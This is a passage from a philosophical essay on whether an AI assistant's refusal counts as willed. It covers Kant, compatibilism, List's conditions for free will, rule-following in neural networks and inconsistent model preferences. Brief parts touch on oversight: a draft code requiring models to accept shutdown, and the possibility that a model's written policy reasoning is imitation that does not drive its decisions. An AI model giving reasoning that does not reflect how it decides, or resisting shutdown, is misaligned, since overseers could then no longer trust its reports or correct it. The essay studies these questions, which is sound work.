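Kant also requires spontaneity, meaning that thinking is something a subject does and not merely something that happens to it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he compares an inadequate idea of freedom to the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once wound up. He thought the comparison held even for a being driven by its own thoughts, if earlier events had determined those thoughts. Showing that the refusal came from the assistant's internal states would therefore not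 be enough for Kant.

The thoughts must also belong to a single subject. Kant held that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. In William James's example, twelve people each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, and nobody thinks the whole sentence. The belief that the user will not repay and the principle about promises can lead to a reasoned refusal only if one subject holds them together. A language model is not much like James's twelve people, because it combines information from the whole conversation when it computes each token. But it may do this without being a subject that can recognise the thoughts as its own. The words "I think" in the assistant's answer do little to settle this, because the model's training data is full of people writing them.

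For Kant, autonomy means being bound by a law that one's own reason gives. An autonomous person keeps promises because they see for themselves that they must. Someone who keeps promises only out of fear of punishment is following a law imposed from outside, which Kant calls heteronomy.

Kant argues that a rational being must act under the idea of freedom. A person deciding whether to help someone cannot treat the answer as already settled by their upbringing. Saying "I was raised to refuse" may explain or predict their behaviour, but they still have to decide. Kant holds that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is free from a practical standpoint. "I won't do this" sounds more like a decision than "I was trained not to do this", but developers can train an AI assistant to write either.

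### Testing a maxim without being a moral agent

These requirements lead many Kantians to deny that a language model has a will. They argue that it gives itself no law and has no desires that it could ascribe to itself and then decide whether to act on. Sanwoolu (2025) agrees that models are not moral agents in Kant's sense but argues that they can still use his method. She compares them to a child who tells the truth because a parent forbids lying, and so does the right thing before understanding why lying is wrong.

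Kant's method tests maxims, which are the principles people act on. One version tells people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a universal law. The user's request can be tested in four steps:

1. **State the maxim.** "When I need money, I will get it by promising to repay it, although I do not intend to."
2. **Make it universal.** Everyone who needs money makes such promises, and everyone knows this.
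3. **Check whether the plan still works.** Nobody would lend money on the strength of a promise, so the user could not get $500 by making one.
4. **Draw the conclusion.** The user cannot consistently will both the plan and a world in which everyone follows it. The maxim fails, and the user must not act on it.

A language model can write out all four steps. It can also test a maxim for its own refusal, such as "When someone asks me to help deceive another person, I will decline, so as not to take part in the deception." The maxim passes because declining would still keep the model from taking part in the deception if everyone else declined too.

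Finding the right maxim to test is harder. Sanwoolu discusses someone who has promised under duress to give Toby $5,000. The person starts from the principle that they should keep their promises, notices the duress, and revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. Sanwoolu thinks this can clearly be universalised, but the result depends on the purpose included in the maxim. "I will break a forced promise in order to keep my money" passes, because people could keep their money this way even if everyone did it. "I will make a promise I do not mean to keep in order to escape a threat" fails, because nobody making threats would accept such a promise. The same person might be acting on both maxims, so somebody has to judge which description matters before the test can produce a result.

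Kant calls this ability practical judgement. Sanwoolu argues that transformers have a functional equivalent in self-attention, which weighs the words of a text in relation to one another. It helps a model distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". This is weak evidence of practical judgement, because telling two meanings of a word apart is much easier than seeing that duress makes a moral difference.

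Her 2024 test of Google's Gemini is more relevant. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for his maxim. Gemini's first answer was that Harry would use the oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and that this could not be universalised. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini produced one in which Harry could not afford a better oven, and described it as one that might pass or fail. It also produced one in which he would use the oven once while working towards a more sustainable solution, and rated this as more likely to pass.

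Gemini had mentioned poverty without being prompted to. But as Sanwoolu notes, it rejected maxims for their bad consequences, such as the depletion of resources, whereas Kant's test is whether there is a contradiction in what Harry wills. Nobody had told Gemini why Harry used the oven, so it also could not identify his maxim.

A model that made none of these mistakes would still not meet Kant's requirements. It could test the user's maxim perfectly and then refuse for an unrelated reason. Even if it refused because of the test, it might have run the test only because its training rewarded doing so. Kant makes a similar point about a shopkeeper who does his duty by charging everyone a fair price, but only to keep their business. Sanwoolu therefore proposes that developers treat models as morally constrained but not morally accountable.

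Parts of the Kantian denial are weaker, though. Sanwoolu says a model's outputs are heteronomous because they are probabilistic and their law comes from external programming. But a random draw is not a law imposed from outside, and although developers may train a model on written principles, they do not program most of what the network learns. The lack of desires is not decisive either. Kant thought that a holy will, which has no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law, would have no duties but would still be a will.

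The most important part of the denial is that a model gives itself no law. This must mean that the model does not see for itself why a principle binds it, which is close to what Keshet's argument from commitment requires. It cannot mean only that the principle came from someone else, because people also learn from others that they should keep promises.

### Compatibilism: responding to reasons

Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop an influential version of this view that focuses on the kind of mechanism that actually produced an action. Ordinary deliberation and a hypnotist's command can lead to the same action, but the person controls it only if the mechanism is their own and responds to reasons.

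In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses their notion of weak reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Suppose the message were going to a kidnapper, and a false promise would free the user's brother. If the assistant would then draft the message because of the danger to the brother, its original refusal came from a weakly reasons-responsive mechanism.

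Requiring only one such situation is a weak condition. An assistant that helped the user deceive red-haired kidnappers but not brown-haired ones would meet it. For moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the mechanism to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. Researchers can look for this pattern by varying the request in many ways and checking whether the assistant responds to the danger to the brother and ignores the kidnapper's hair colour.

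This kind of control does not require indeterminism, because the test compares situations with different reasons. With the temperature at zero, an assistant could refuse every time in the original case and help every time in the kidnapping case. The definition of reasons-responsiveness also does not mention consciousness, since it concerns what a mechanism would do, whether or not it has experiences.

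Fischer and Ravizza also think that a person can be responsible for an action even if they could not have avoided it. Suppose a separate filter would have blocked the message if the assistant had drafted it, so the user would not have received it either way. The filter played no part in the assistant's refusal, so it is not evidence about the mechanism that produced the refusal.

### Free will as a feature of agents

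List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, does require alternatives. On this account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its intentional states cause its actions by making a difference to them.

List applies the second condition to Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but not without abandoning his values. An assistant that writes "I can't help with that" might be in a similar position.

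A complete description of the network, its input and its software settings may leave only one possible output. List replies that whether an agent has alternatives depends on its description as an agent. A description of what the assistant represents and aims at may leave both drafting and declining open, even if a description of every calculation does not. Many incompatibilists would object that leaving details out of a description does not give a system an option it lacks. List answers that the sciences of human behaviour also explain choices at the level of agents, and that these explanations presuppose alternatives.

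The third condition requires that the assistant would not have declined if it had not represented the promise as false, and that it would decline again in other similar circumstances if it represented a promise as false. Researchers can test the first requirement by deleting the user's remark about not repaying or by editing the network's internal state.

For List, an AI system has free will only if describing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A chess program can be described as choosing the best move, but it can also be described as a fixed rule that takes it from one position to the next. List sees no need to describe the program as choosing, because the fixed rule explains it equally well.

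The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further and argues that some systems already qualify. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes how he applied the three conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and to fictional killer drones with the cognitive abilities of current unmanned aircraft. Both seemed to meet all three. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that anything that meets the conditions must be said to have free will. But a fictional drone shows only what the conditions imply, and critics doubt that the conditions are sufficient.

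List is more cautious about current systems and thinks moral responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will. List and Keshet could therefore agree that the assistant is not morally responsible for refusing but disagree about whether it chose to refuse.

It is easy to mistake other kinds of influence for responsiveness to reasons. In an early experiment, Porter (2024, *Moral Agency in Silico*) gave language models moral dilemmas at a temperature of zero, then added personal relationships or social pressure, and counted a changed judgement as evidence of reasons-responsiveness. But an assistant that drafts a false promise once the user says all their friends do this has probably given in to pressure, not responded to a good reason. A better test would include some changes that should alter the judgement and some that should not.

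Sekatskaya argues that current models show some reasons-responsiveness because developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone asked to assess a friend's mediocre novel has to work out how to be honest without being cruel, and no exact algorithm settles this. Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. Perhaps it could, but responding to other people's reasons does not establish that it has this further ability. A good negotiator, for example, can work out what each side has reason to accept without sharing either side's aims.

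### The objection that training chose the values

Critics can object that even if the assistant responds to reasons, its developers chose what it would count as a reason. The developers rewarded honest answers, so on this view the assistant's refusal expresses their values.

A woman might refuse to write the same message because her parents brought her up to be honest. They praised her for telling the truth and punished her for lying, and she did not choose her parents or her temperament. List points out that judges do not ask whether a defendant controlled the whole process that formed their character, because nobody could pass that test. If the origin of the assistant's values is enough to show that its refusal was not its own, then the woman's refusal was not her own either.

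Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument suggests that it may not matter whether developers shape a model more deliberately and precisely than parents shape a child. Pereboom imagines a man who commits a murder for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for moral responsibility. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate his reasoning as he makes the decision. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trained him to reason selfishly, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that the man is not responsible in the first version, that no relevant difference separates each version from the next, and that he is therefore not responsible in the fourth. Some compatibilists reply that he is responsible in all four. Neither side gives a reason to treat a trained model differently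 from a person with a strict upbringing.

The Vatican also says that training on data is unlike growing up, because a person's moral formation involves a body, relationships and a personal history. Lacking these may affect how well a model understands honesty, but it would take a further argument to show that the assistant cannot control its refusal without them.

A more important difference is that the woman can revise her values. She may decide at thirty that her parents were too strict about white lies, and live differently afterwards. A typical assistant can reconsider a judgement during a conversation, but its weights do not change, so it cannot itself revise its lasting values. Sekatskaya holds that an agent develops its character freely only if it changes itself in line with its own values and higher-order goals, without its programmers overriding them. Fischer and Ravizza likewise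 think that people make the mechanism behind their actions their own partly by coming to see themselves as the source of those actions.

Developers can also retrain the assistant to draft the false promise tomorrow, without giving it any reason to change its mind. Parents have no such power over an adult. The assistant's values are therefore less its own than the woman's are hers, though the difference would shrink if developers built systems that kept learning from experience and could examine and revise their own values. The possibility of retraining does not show that today's refusal was outside the assistant's control, since a person who will be brainwashed next week can still act freely today.

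Experiments can check some of what each account requires before the assistant's refusal would count as willed:

| Account | What the refusal requires | Can experiments check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | A desire for an end | Partly. They can look for a lasting goal, but not show that the end seems good to the assistant. |
| Aristotle | Declining for honesty's sake, from a settled character | Partly. They can reword the request or change what the assistant believes its grader rewards. |
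| Aquinas | An inclination that follows an understanding of the good | Partly. They can test moral judgement on unfamiliar cases. |
| Aquinas | An intellect that is not the activity of a bodily organ | No. |
| Kant | A representation of the principle that produces the refusal | Yes, by editing the network's internal states. |
| Kant | Spontaneity and a single subject of thought | Only in part. They can show that the network combines information. |
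| Kant | A self-given law and action under the idea of freedom | There is no agreed test. |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A mechanism that responds to reasons in an understandable pattern | Yes, by varying relevant and irrelevant details. |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A mechanism that is the assistant's own | Partly. They can test whether it treats itself as the source of its actions over time. |
| List | Intentional agency and causal control | Largely, by comparing explanations and changing internal states. |
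| List | Alternative courses of action | Only if alternatives at the level of agents are enough. |
| Sekatskaya | Free character development | Yes, in systems that can change their own lasting values. |

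## Programmed rules, learned rules and pattern matching

Many older AI systems carried out rules that someone wrote, but language models do not work this way. An assistant built on a language model can refuse to draft a false promise without containing a line of code that forbids false promises, and its developers may never have written that rule in a form that a computer can execute. Popular descriptions of AI often picture a system as carrying out written rules, which makes it easy to lose sight of Kant's contrast between acting on a law and merely behaving in line with one.

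### Agents with written rules

AI researchers traditionally used the term "deliberative agent" for a program that keeps an explicit model of the world, made of symbols, and decides what to do by reasoning with those symbols. They began building planners of this kind in the early 1970s. In 1988 Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans, worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack on an early design for belief–desire–intention (BDI) software. Such a program stores beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and runs through a fixed cycle. Suppose it is arranging a trip to a meeting and receives a message that the 9:00 train is cancelled:

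1. It revises its beliefs by deleting the entry for the 9:00 train.
2. It generates options from its beliefs and intentions, such as the 10:00 train, a bus and a flight.
3. It filters the options. The flight conflicts with an existing intention to spend less than $100, so the program drops it and forms an intention to take the 10:00 train.
4. It selects an action, which is to buy the ticket.

A programmer can find the entry that ruled out the flight and change it to make the flight an option again. In such a program, "belief" and "intention" are names for its parts, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. But these programs often failed in changing surroundings because they could not replan quickly enough.

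As Millière and Buckner explain, a language model learns from data instead of following explicitly programmed rules. People write some of its rules, such as the formula each unit of the network uses to combine its inputs, but that formula is the same whatever the conversation is about. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes between levels of the system. All units follow the same principles, and the hardware beneath them obeys the same laws of physics. What a network does with a particular input depends on patterns of activity across many units, and training determines how one pattern leads to the next.

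Some systems combine programmed and learned rules. The developers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, combined learned networks with the rules of the game and a method they programmed for searching through possible continuations. Agents built on language models also combine the two. If the surrounding software blocks every purchase above $500, that written rule limits the agent's spending, whatever the network has learned.

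### Three senses of following a rule

A network can also follow rules that nobody programmed, but the claim that it does so can mean three things:

- Its behaviour fits a rule. The assistant takes the gamble whenever the gamble has the higher expected value.
- Its mechanism implements a rule. Activity that represents the chance of winning combines with activity that represents the prize in a way that amounts to multiplication, and the result settles the choice.
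- It consults a rule. The assistant has the instruction "maximise expected value" in its input or has learned it, works out what the instruction requires here, and chooses accordingly.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum show that a mind's thinking can fit a logical rule without implementing it, and the reverse. Someone who eats a banana for breakfast every day might come to think "I will eat something yellow" whenever they expect tomorrow's banana. That step fits good reasoning, but it comes from repetition rather than logic. A mind could also implement a logical rule even if constant interruptions kept it from completing most of the steps. On their definition, a mind implements a rule if, other things being equal, a thought that satisfies the rule's "if" part will lead to one that satisfies its "then" part.

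They also describe an experiment on people by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. A mere association between the two would normally work in both directions, so the result suggests that people have the rule built in and apply it without consulting it.

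A belief can stop a person from following a consulted rule. Someone who wants to arrive early and believes that a taxi would get them there may still not take one, because they also believe it would cost too much. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, no belief can interrupt a built-in rule in that way; only something at a lower level can, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. A system that consults rules must also have some built-in ones, or it would face the regress that Carroll described.

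### What makes a procedure general

Shea suggests that one way to make the difference between rules and associations precise is to ask how far a step depends on the particular contents it connects. Shea calls a step content-specific if it is reliable only because of those contents. For example, moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because dogs bark, and it doesn't help determine whether parrots fly. The step from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is general, because it would work equally well for robins.

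People use both kinds of step, often with the same concept. Content-specific steps are quick but take much experience to learn. General procedures can handle unfamiliar cases, but the thinker has to find the relevant information among everything they know. Shea adds that networks can learn general procedures. One network with an added memory learned to identify who filled a given role in a story, even when the answer went against the correlations in its training data.

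Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's "bare inferential transition" requires not only generality but also a logical rule and thoughts structured like sentences. There is a right way to divide the sentence "Bananas are often yellow" into parts, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana depicts part of the banana. A built-in routine that moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not qualify, because its rule is about rain and streets. The transition is "bare" because the thinker need not be disposed to endorse it.

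Buckner sets a minimum standard for inference that is meant to include animals. A thinker can infer by judging how similar the present situation is to earlier ones, using rules of thumb that suit its environment. This requires neither sentence-like thoughts nor logical rules. Millière and Buckner say that to meet this standard, a language model would need procedures that generalise and respond to structure, not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

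An assistant could meet one of the three standards without meeting the others. An assistant that recognised a gamble as favourable because it resembled earlier gambles in the features that matter could meet Buckner's standard but not the other two. One that multiplied the chance of winning by the prize, whatever their values, would use a general procedure, though it might not represent the chance and the prize in anything like sentences. One that had memorised the answers to textbook gambles would meet none of the standards.

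### The case for pattern matching

Subbarao Kambhampati and other sceptics hold that language models succeed mainly by matching patterns. Models do more than repeat stored text, as a crude version of this view claims, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful version is that they interpolate, doing well on problems close to their training examples and becoming unreliable further away. One reason to believe this is that small changes to familiar puzzles can make models fail them.

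Experiments with artificial languages give a cleaner test, because researchers can control all of the network's training data. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers were almost perfect at using known words in familiar structures but failed almost completely when they had to nest phrases more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced part of the failure to accidental features of the test, and removing these improved performance significantly. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues also found that models can do better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning steps. That would be surprising if models solved the problems by applying the rules that valid steps express.

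The network trained on Othello moves may be the sceptics' best example. It has an internal representation of the board, which affects the moves it predicts. In Othello a player traps a line of opposing discs and flips them, and a single rule covers every square and direction. Later work, which Millière and Buckner summarise, found that the network seems to use a "bag of heuristics" instead, a large collection of separate local rules that sometimes conflict and whose results it combines. One of these might apply only to discs flipped in one direction from one corner. The network's moves can therefore fit the rules of Othello very closely even though nothing inside it implements them in general form. This also means that a network can represent something, and use the representation, without having a general procedure for working it out.

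Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more theoretical case. Training rewards a language model for matching the statistics of its data, and nothing in that objective forces it to treat logically equivalent texts alike. Højer therefore regards apparent reasoning as approximate invariance, which means that the probabilities stay roughly the same when a change to the text leaves its logic intact. One can measure the departure from invariance with the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities p and q:

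V(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

If an assistant takes the gamble with probability 0.9, but only 0.7 when the user mentions the sure $5 first, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Perfect invariance would give 0. Højer proposes a second measure for particular rules of logic. If a model always gives the valid conclusion a probability of at least 0.95, its shortfall on that rule is at most 0.05.

These are useful measures of whether a model's behaviour fits a rule, but they are not enough to support Højer's conclusion that models do not reason. The probabilities a system gives for each input don't show how it arrives at them, and a program that proves theorems by applying written rules could be described in the same terms. A model also could not simply look up its answers, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A network therefore has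 to compress what it learns. It may do so with general procedures, local heuristics or both, and finding out which requires examining its internal workings. Højer is right that training does not guarantee logical consistency, but a general mechanism can still fail in some cases.

### A network that learned to track variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) looked inside a small transformer as it learned. They trained it on 450,000 programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines each set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the transformer had to give the value of the letter named in the last line. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. Chains like this had up to four steps, and other assignments served as distractions.

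The network went through three stages. In the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network had learned that the digit on the first or second line was often the answer. This worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. After a long plateau, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9% on programs the network had not seen in training.

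To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues ran the finished network on pairs of programs that differed in one digit, for example k = 2 and k = 7. They copied the internal activity at one position from the k = 7 run into the k = 2 run and checked whether the answer became 7. In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the value moved along the chain from line to line as it passed through the network's layers. One component handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network reused a procedure instead of learning each case separately. The network also stored digits and letter names in separate parts of its activity. Swapping only the digit part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part 87%.

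Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of a general procedure, and the interventions justify that description. The result is good evidence against the view that transformers can learn only content-specific patterns. But the tests included no chains longer than four steps, and a network that uses its layers to follow a chain will presumably run out of layers on a long enough one. The researchers also lost track of the value partway along the four-step chains, so part of the method remains unexplained. It is unclear whether the procedure counts as a bare inferential transition, because nobody has shown that the network's representations have the structure of sentences.

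At the end of training, the network still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the general method only where the shortcut would have failed. A model can therefore have a rule without always using it, so finding a shortcut is not evidence that the rule is missing.

### A syllogism circuit that world knowledge can override

Wu and colleagues trained their network only on these programs. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model pretrained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to C, the correct answer, than to B.

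The model reaches C by correcting a mistake. Its early layers favour B, because B followed "All A are" the first time. Other components detect that B occurs twice, and one of them suppresses it. Later components carry C to the end of the text. Performance fell when the researchers disabled this circuit, and recovered fully when they disabled the rest of the attention system instead. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each".

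When the arguments used real words instead of letters, the result depended on whether the premises were true. With true premises, such as that all men are humans and all humans are mortal, the circuit was again both necessary and sufficient. With false ones, such as that all pilots are people and all people are blond, it was still necessary, but it could no longer restore the model's performance by itself. Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, which makes no difference to its logic. This had almost no effect on average with letters, but with words it reduced the margin by which the model favored the right answer over the wrong one. They conclude that knowledge from pretraining interferes with the circuit.

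They tested other small models as well. The figures give the share of arguments that each completed correctly:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Pythia (1B) | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Pythia (410M) | 99% | 40% | 51% |

False premises lowered the scores of the Llama and Qwen models but not those of the Pythia models, so the interference is not always a preference for true conclusions.

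Interference does not show that the model lacks a rule. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a rule can be built into one system even if another sometimes interrupts it. People are also more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable, though in one experiment by Handley and colleagues (2011), believability hardly affected participants' judgements of whether a conclusion followed.

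A better reason for doubt is that the rule may be "suppress the term that occurs twice", which gives the right answer for these arguments but is not a principle of logic. From "All A are B" and "All C are B", nothing follows about whether all A are C, yet a model that simply suppressed B might still answer C. GPT-2 Medium got more than 60% right on only four of the 15 valid forms that Kim and colleagues tried, and less than 10% on three. The circuit is general in Shea's sense within a narrow range, but that is well short of a general grasp of syllogisms. The result comes from small models and does not establish a limit on what larger ones can learn.

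### Rules written in ordinary language

Developers write rules for language models, mostly in prose that the models learn from or read. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, a developer's instructions normally override a user's, and neither can override OpenAI's most basic rules.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained reasoning models to reason over written safety policies. They first gave a model requests along with the policy and collected answers in which its written reasoning applied the policy well. They then trained a model on those requests, reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the input, so that the model had to learn the policy's content. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model, which could see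 the policy, judged to comply with it.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. It grants that rules are predictable and harder to argue around, but says that they can fail in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore explains its reasons for the behaviour it wants, but still absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

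Microsoft puts more weight on firm limits in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These aims call for different kinds of rule-following. A model that consults its rules can find a reason to set one aside. Anthropic wants that flexibility in most situations, but for shutdown, Microsoft would presumably prefer a disposition that no argument could override.

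### Conforming to a rule or consulting it

A model trained on a written rule may or may not consult it when deciding what to do. Suppose a policy says that the assistant must not help a user deceive someone else. Training could teach the assistant to recall that sentence and work out whether it applies. It could instead teach the assistant to refuse messages that mention borrowing and not repaying, and to quote the policy when it refuses. Either assistant would refuse to draft the false promise to the friend and would give the same explanation. Deliberative alignment makes the first outcome more likely than training on refusals alone would, because its examples contain reasoning about the policy. But a model can also learn to imitate such reasoning, so the reasoning it writes may not produce its decision.

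Unfamiliar cases can partly distinguish an assistant that has learned the intended rule from one that has learned only a surface pattern. The latter might refuse to write "I'll never pay you back!" as a joke between friends who both know the money was a gift. It might also agree to write "I'll pay you on Friday" for a user who mentions moving abroad on Thursday and changing their number. An assistant that handles both cases correctly has learned something close to the intended rule, but it may have that rule built in without consulting it.

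Changing the rule is a better test. If the policy is in the input, researchers can add an exception that nobody would guess, such as permission to draft deceptive messages for use in a board game, and see whether the assistant applies it to games not in the examples. If the assistant learned the policy in training, they could borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies on documents containing opposite versions of an arbitrary clause. If each copy followed its own version in new situations, both would be using the policy's content. The clause has to be arbitrary because a model could arrive at a sensible one from its general habits.

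Researchers could then look for the clause inside the network, as Wu and colleagues did for the digits, and replace the representation of one version with the representation of the other. If the assistant's decisions changed to match, the stated rule would have helped produce those decisions. If only the quotation in the explanation changed, the assistant would be conforming to the rule and citing it afterwards.

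A failure on these tests would be harder to interpret, since an assistant might understand a new clause and still follow stronger habits from earlier training. Anthropic's approach is also difficult to test because a document that relies on judgement often allows more than one answer. Researchers would have to change the reasons stated in the document and check whether the model's judgements shifted in the direction the new reasons support.

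## Whether one stable set of preferences lies behind a model's choices

A model can reliably apply a learned rule without having a settled ranking of the outcomes it chooses between. Noise around a single ranking can explain only some of the cases where models contradict themselves, though researchers such as Mazeika and colleagues usually attribute the contradictions to it.

### What noise around one ranking can explain

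Write p(A,B) for the share of occasions on which a model picks A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if p(A,B) ≥ ½ and p(B,C) ≥ ½, then p(A,C) ≥ max( p(A,B), p(B,C) )

If a model slightly prefers A to B and B to C, the gap between A and C is the widest of the three, so noise should reverse that choice least often. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this condition, and a rate of 40% would also make the model's usual choices form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

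Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven fairly small open models. In each of four tasks, each model compared every pair from a list of 50 items. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the American city with the larger population, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

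Some of the answers formed cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the violations. They ordered the items by average win rate and let the chance of picking one item over another rise with the gap between them, along whatever curve fitted best. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The real answers broke the condition by more than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They still did so within each combination of wording and order, so the model's reaction to a changed prompt cannot fully explain the violations. With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by about nine percentage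 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The test assumes that noise affects every option in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a more flexible model that gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of 8.5, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5. A is then picked over B 53% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C only 66% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean utilities rank A first, B second and C third. Some of the violations may therefore come from options with especially high variance. But unequal variances cannot produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

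### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections in 1785. Suppose a model uses each of three orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering in use | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | B | B | C |
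| C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A, two-thirds | B, two-thirds | C, two-thirds |

The model picks A over B and B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though each answer came from a transitive ordering.

The researchers fitted a mixture of this kind to the answers. If π_k is the share of the time that ordering k is in use and θ_ik is the score of item i in that ordering, the probability of picking i over j is

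p_ij = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)) ]

The term α_k is the chance that the model just tosses a coin, which some models announce that they are doing when a dilemma is hard. To count the orderings, the researchers used exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), which equals 1 if one ordering is always in use and 3 if three are in use equally often. Their estimates were:

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
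|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

The fitting procedure did not converge properly in the cases marked with an asterisk. It also allowed at most five orderings and reliably recovered up to four in tests on artificial data, so a figure near five indicates only that there are many orderings.

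One preference ordering was enough in eight of the 28 cases. The human figure comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment, and reflects disagreement between people. In the human data, an ordering that protects children and pregnant women received about 59% of the weight, one that protects doctors and executives received 26%, and a third received 15%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one. Although DeepSeek-R1 14B is a single network, it gave more varied answers to these dilemmas than the whole human sample.

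The mixture predicted left-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But it doesn't explain why Gemma 4 31B still broke strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas when wording and order were fixed, because the method found only one ordering there. Gemma may have compared different pairs on different features, like the car buyer who looks at speed for one pair of cars and safety for the next.

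It is also unclear what the orderings represent. Chawla and colleagues call a model a "parliament of thoughts" and interpret the orderings on moral questions as distinct systems of value. But models also showed several orderings for city populations, where values play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. Counting the orderings does not show whether they reflect confusion or several systems of value, and nobody has yet matched the orderings to anything inside a network.

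### Prices that do not add up

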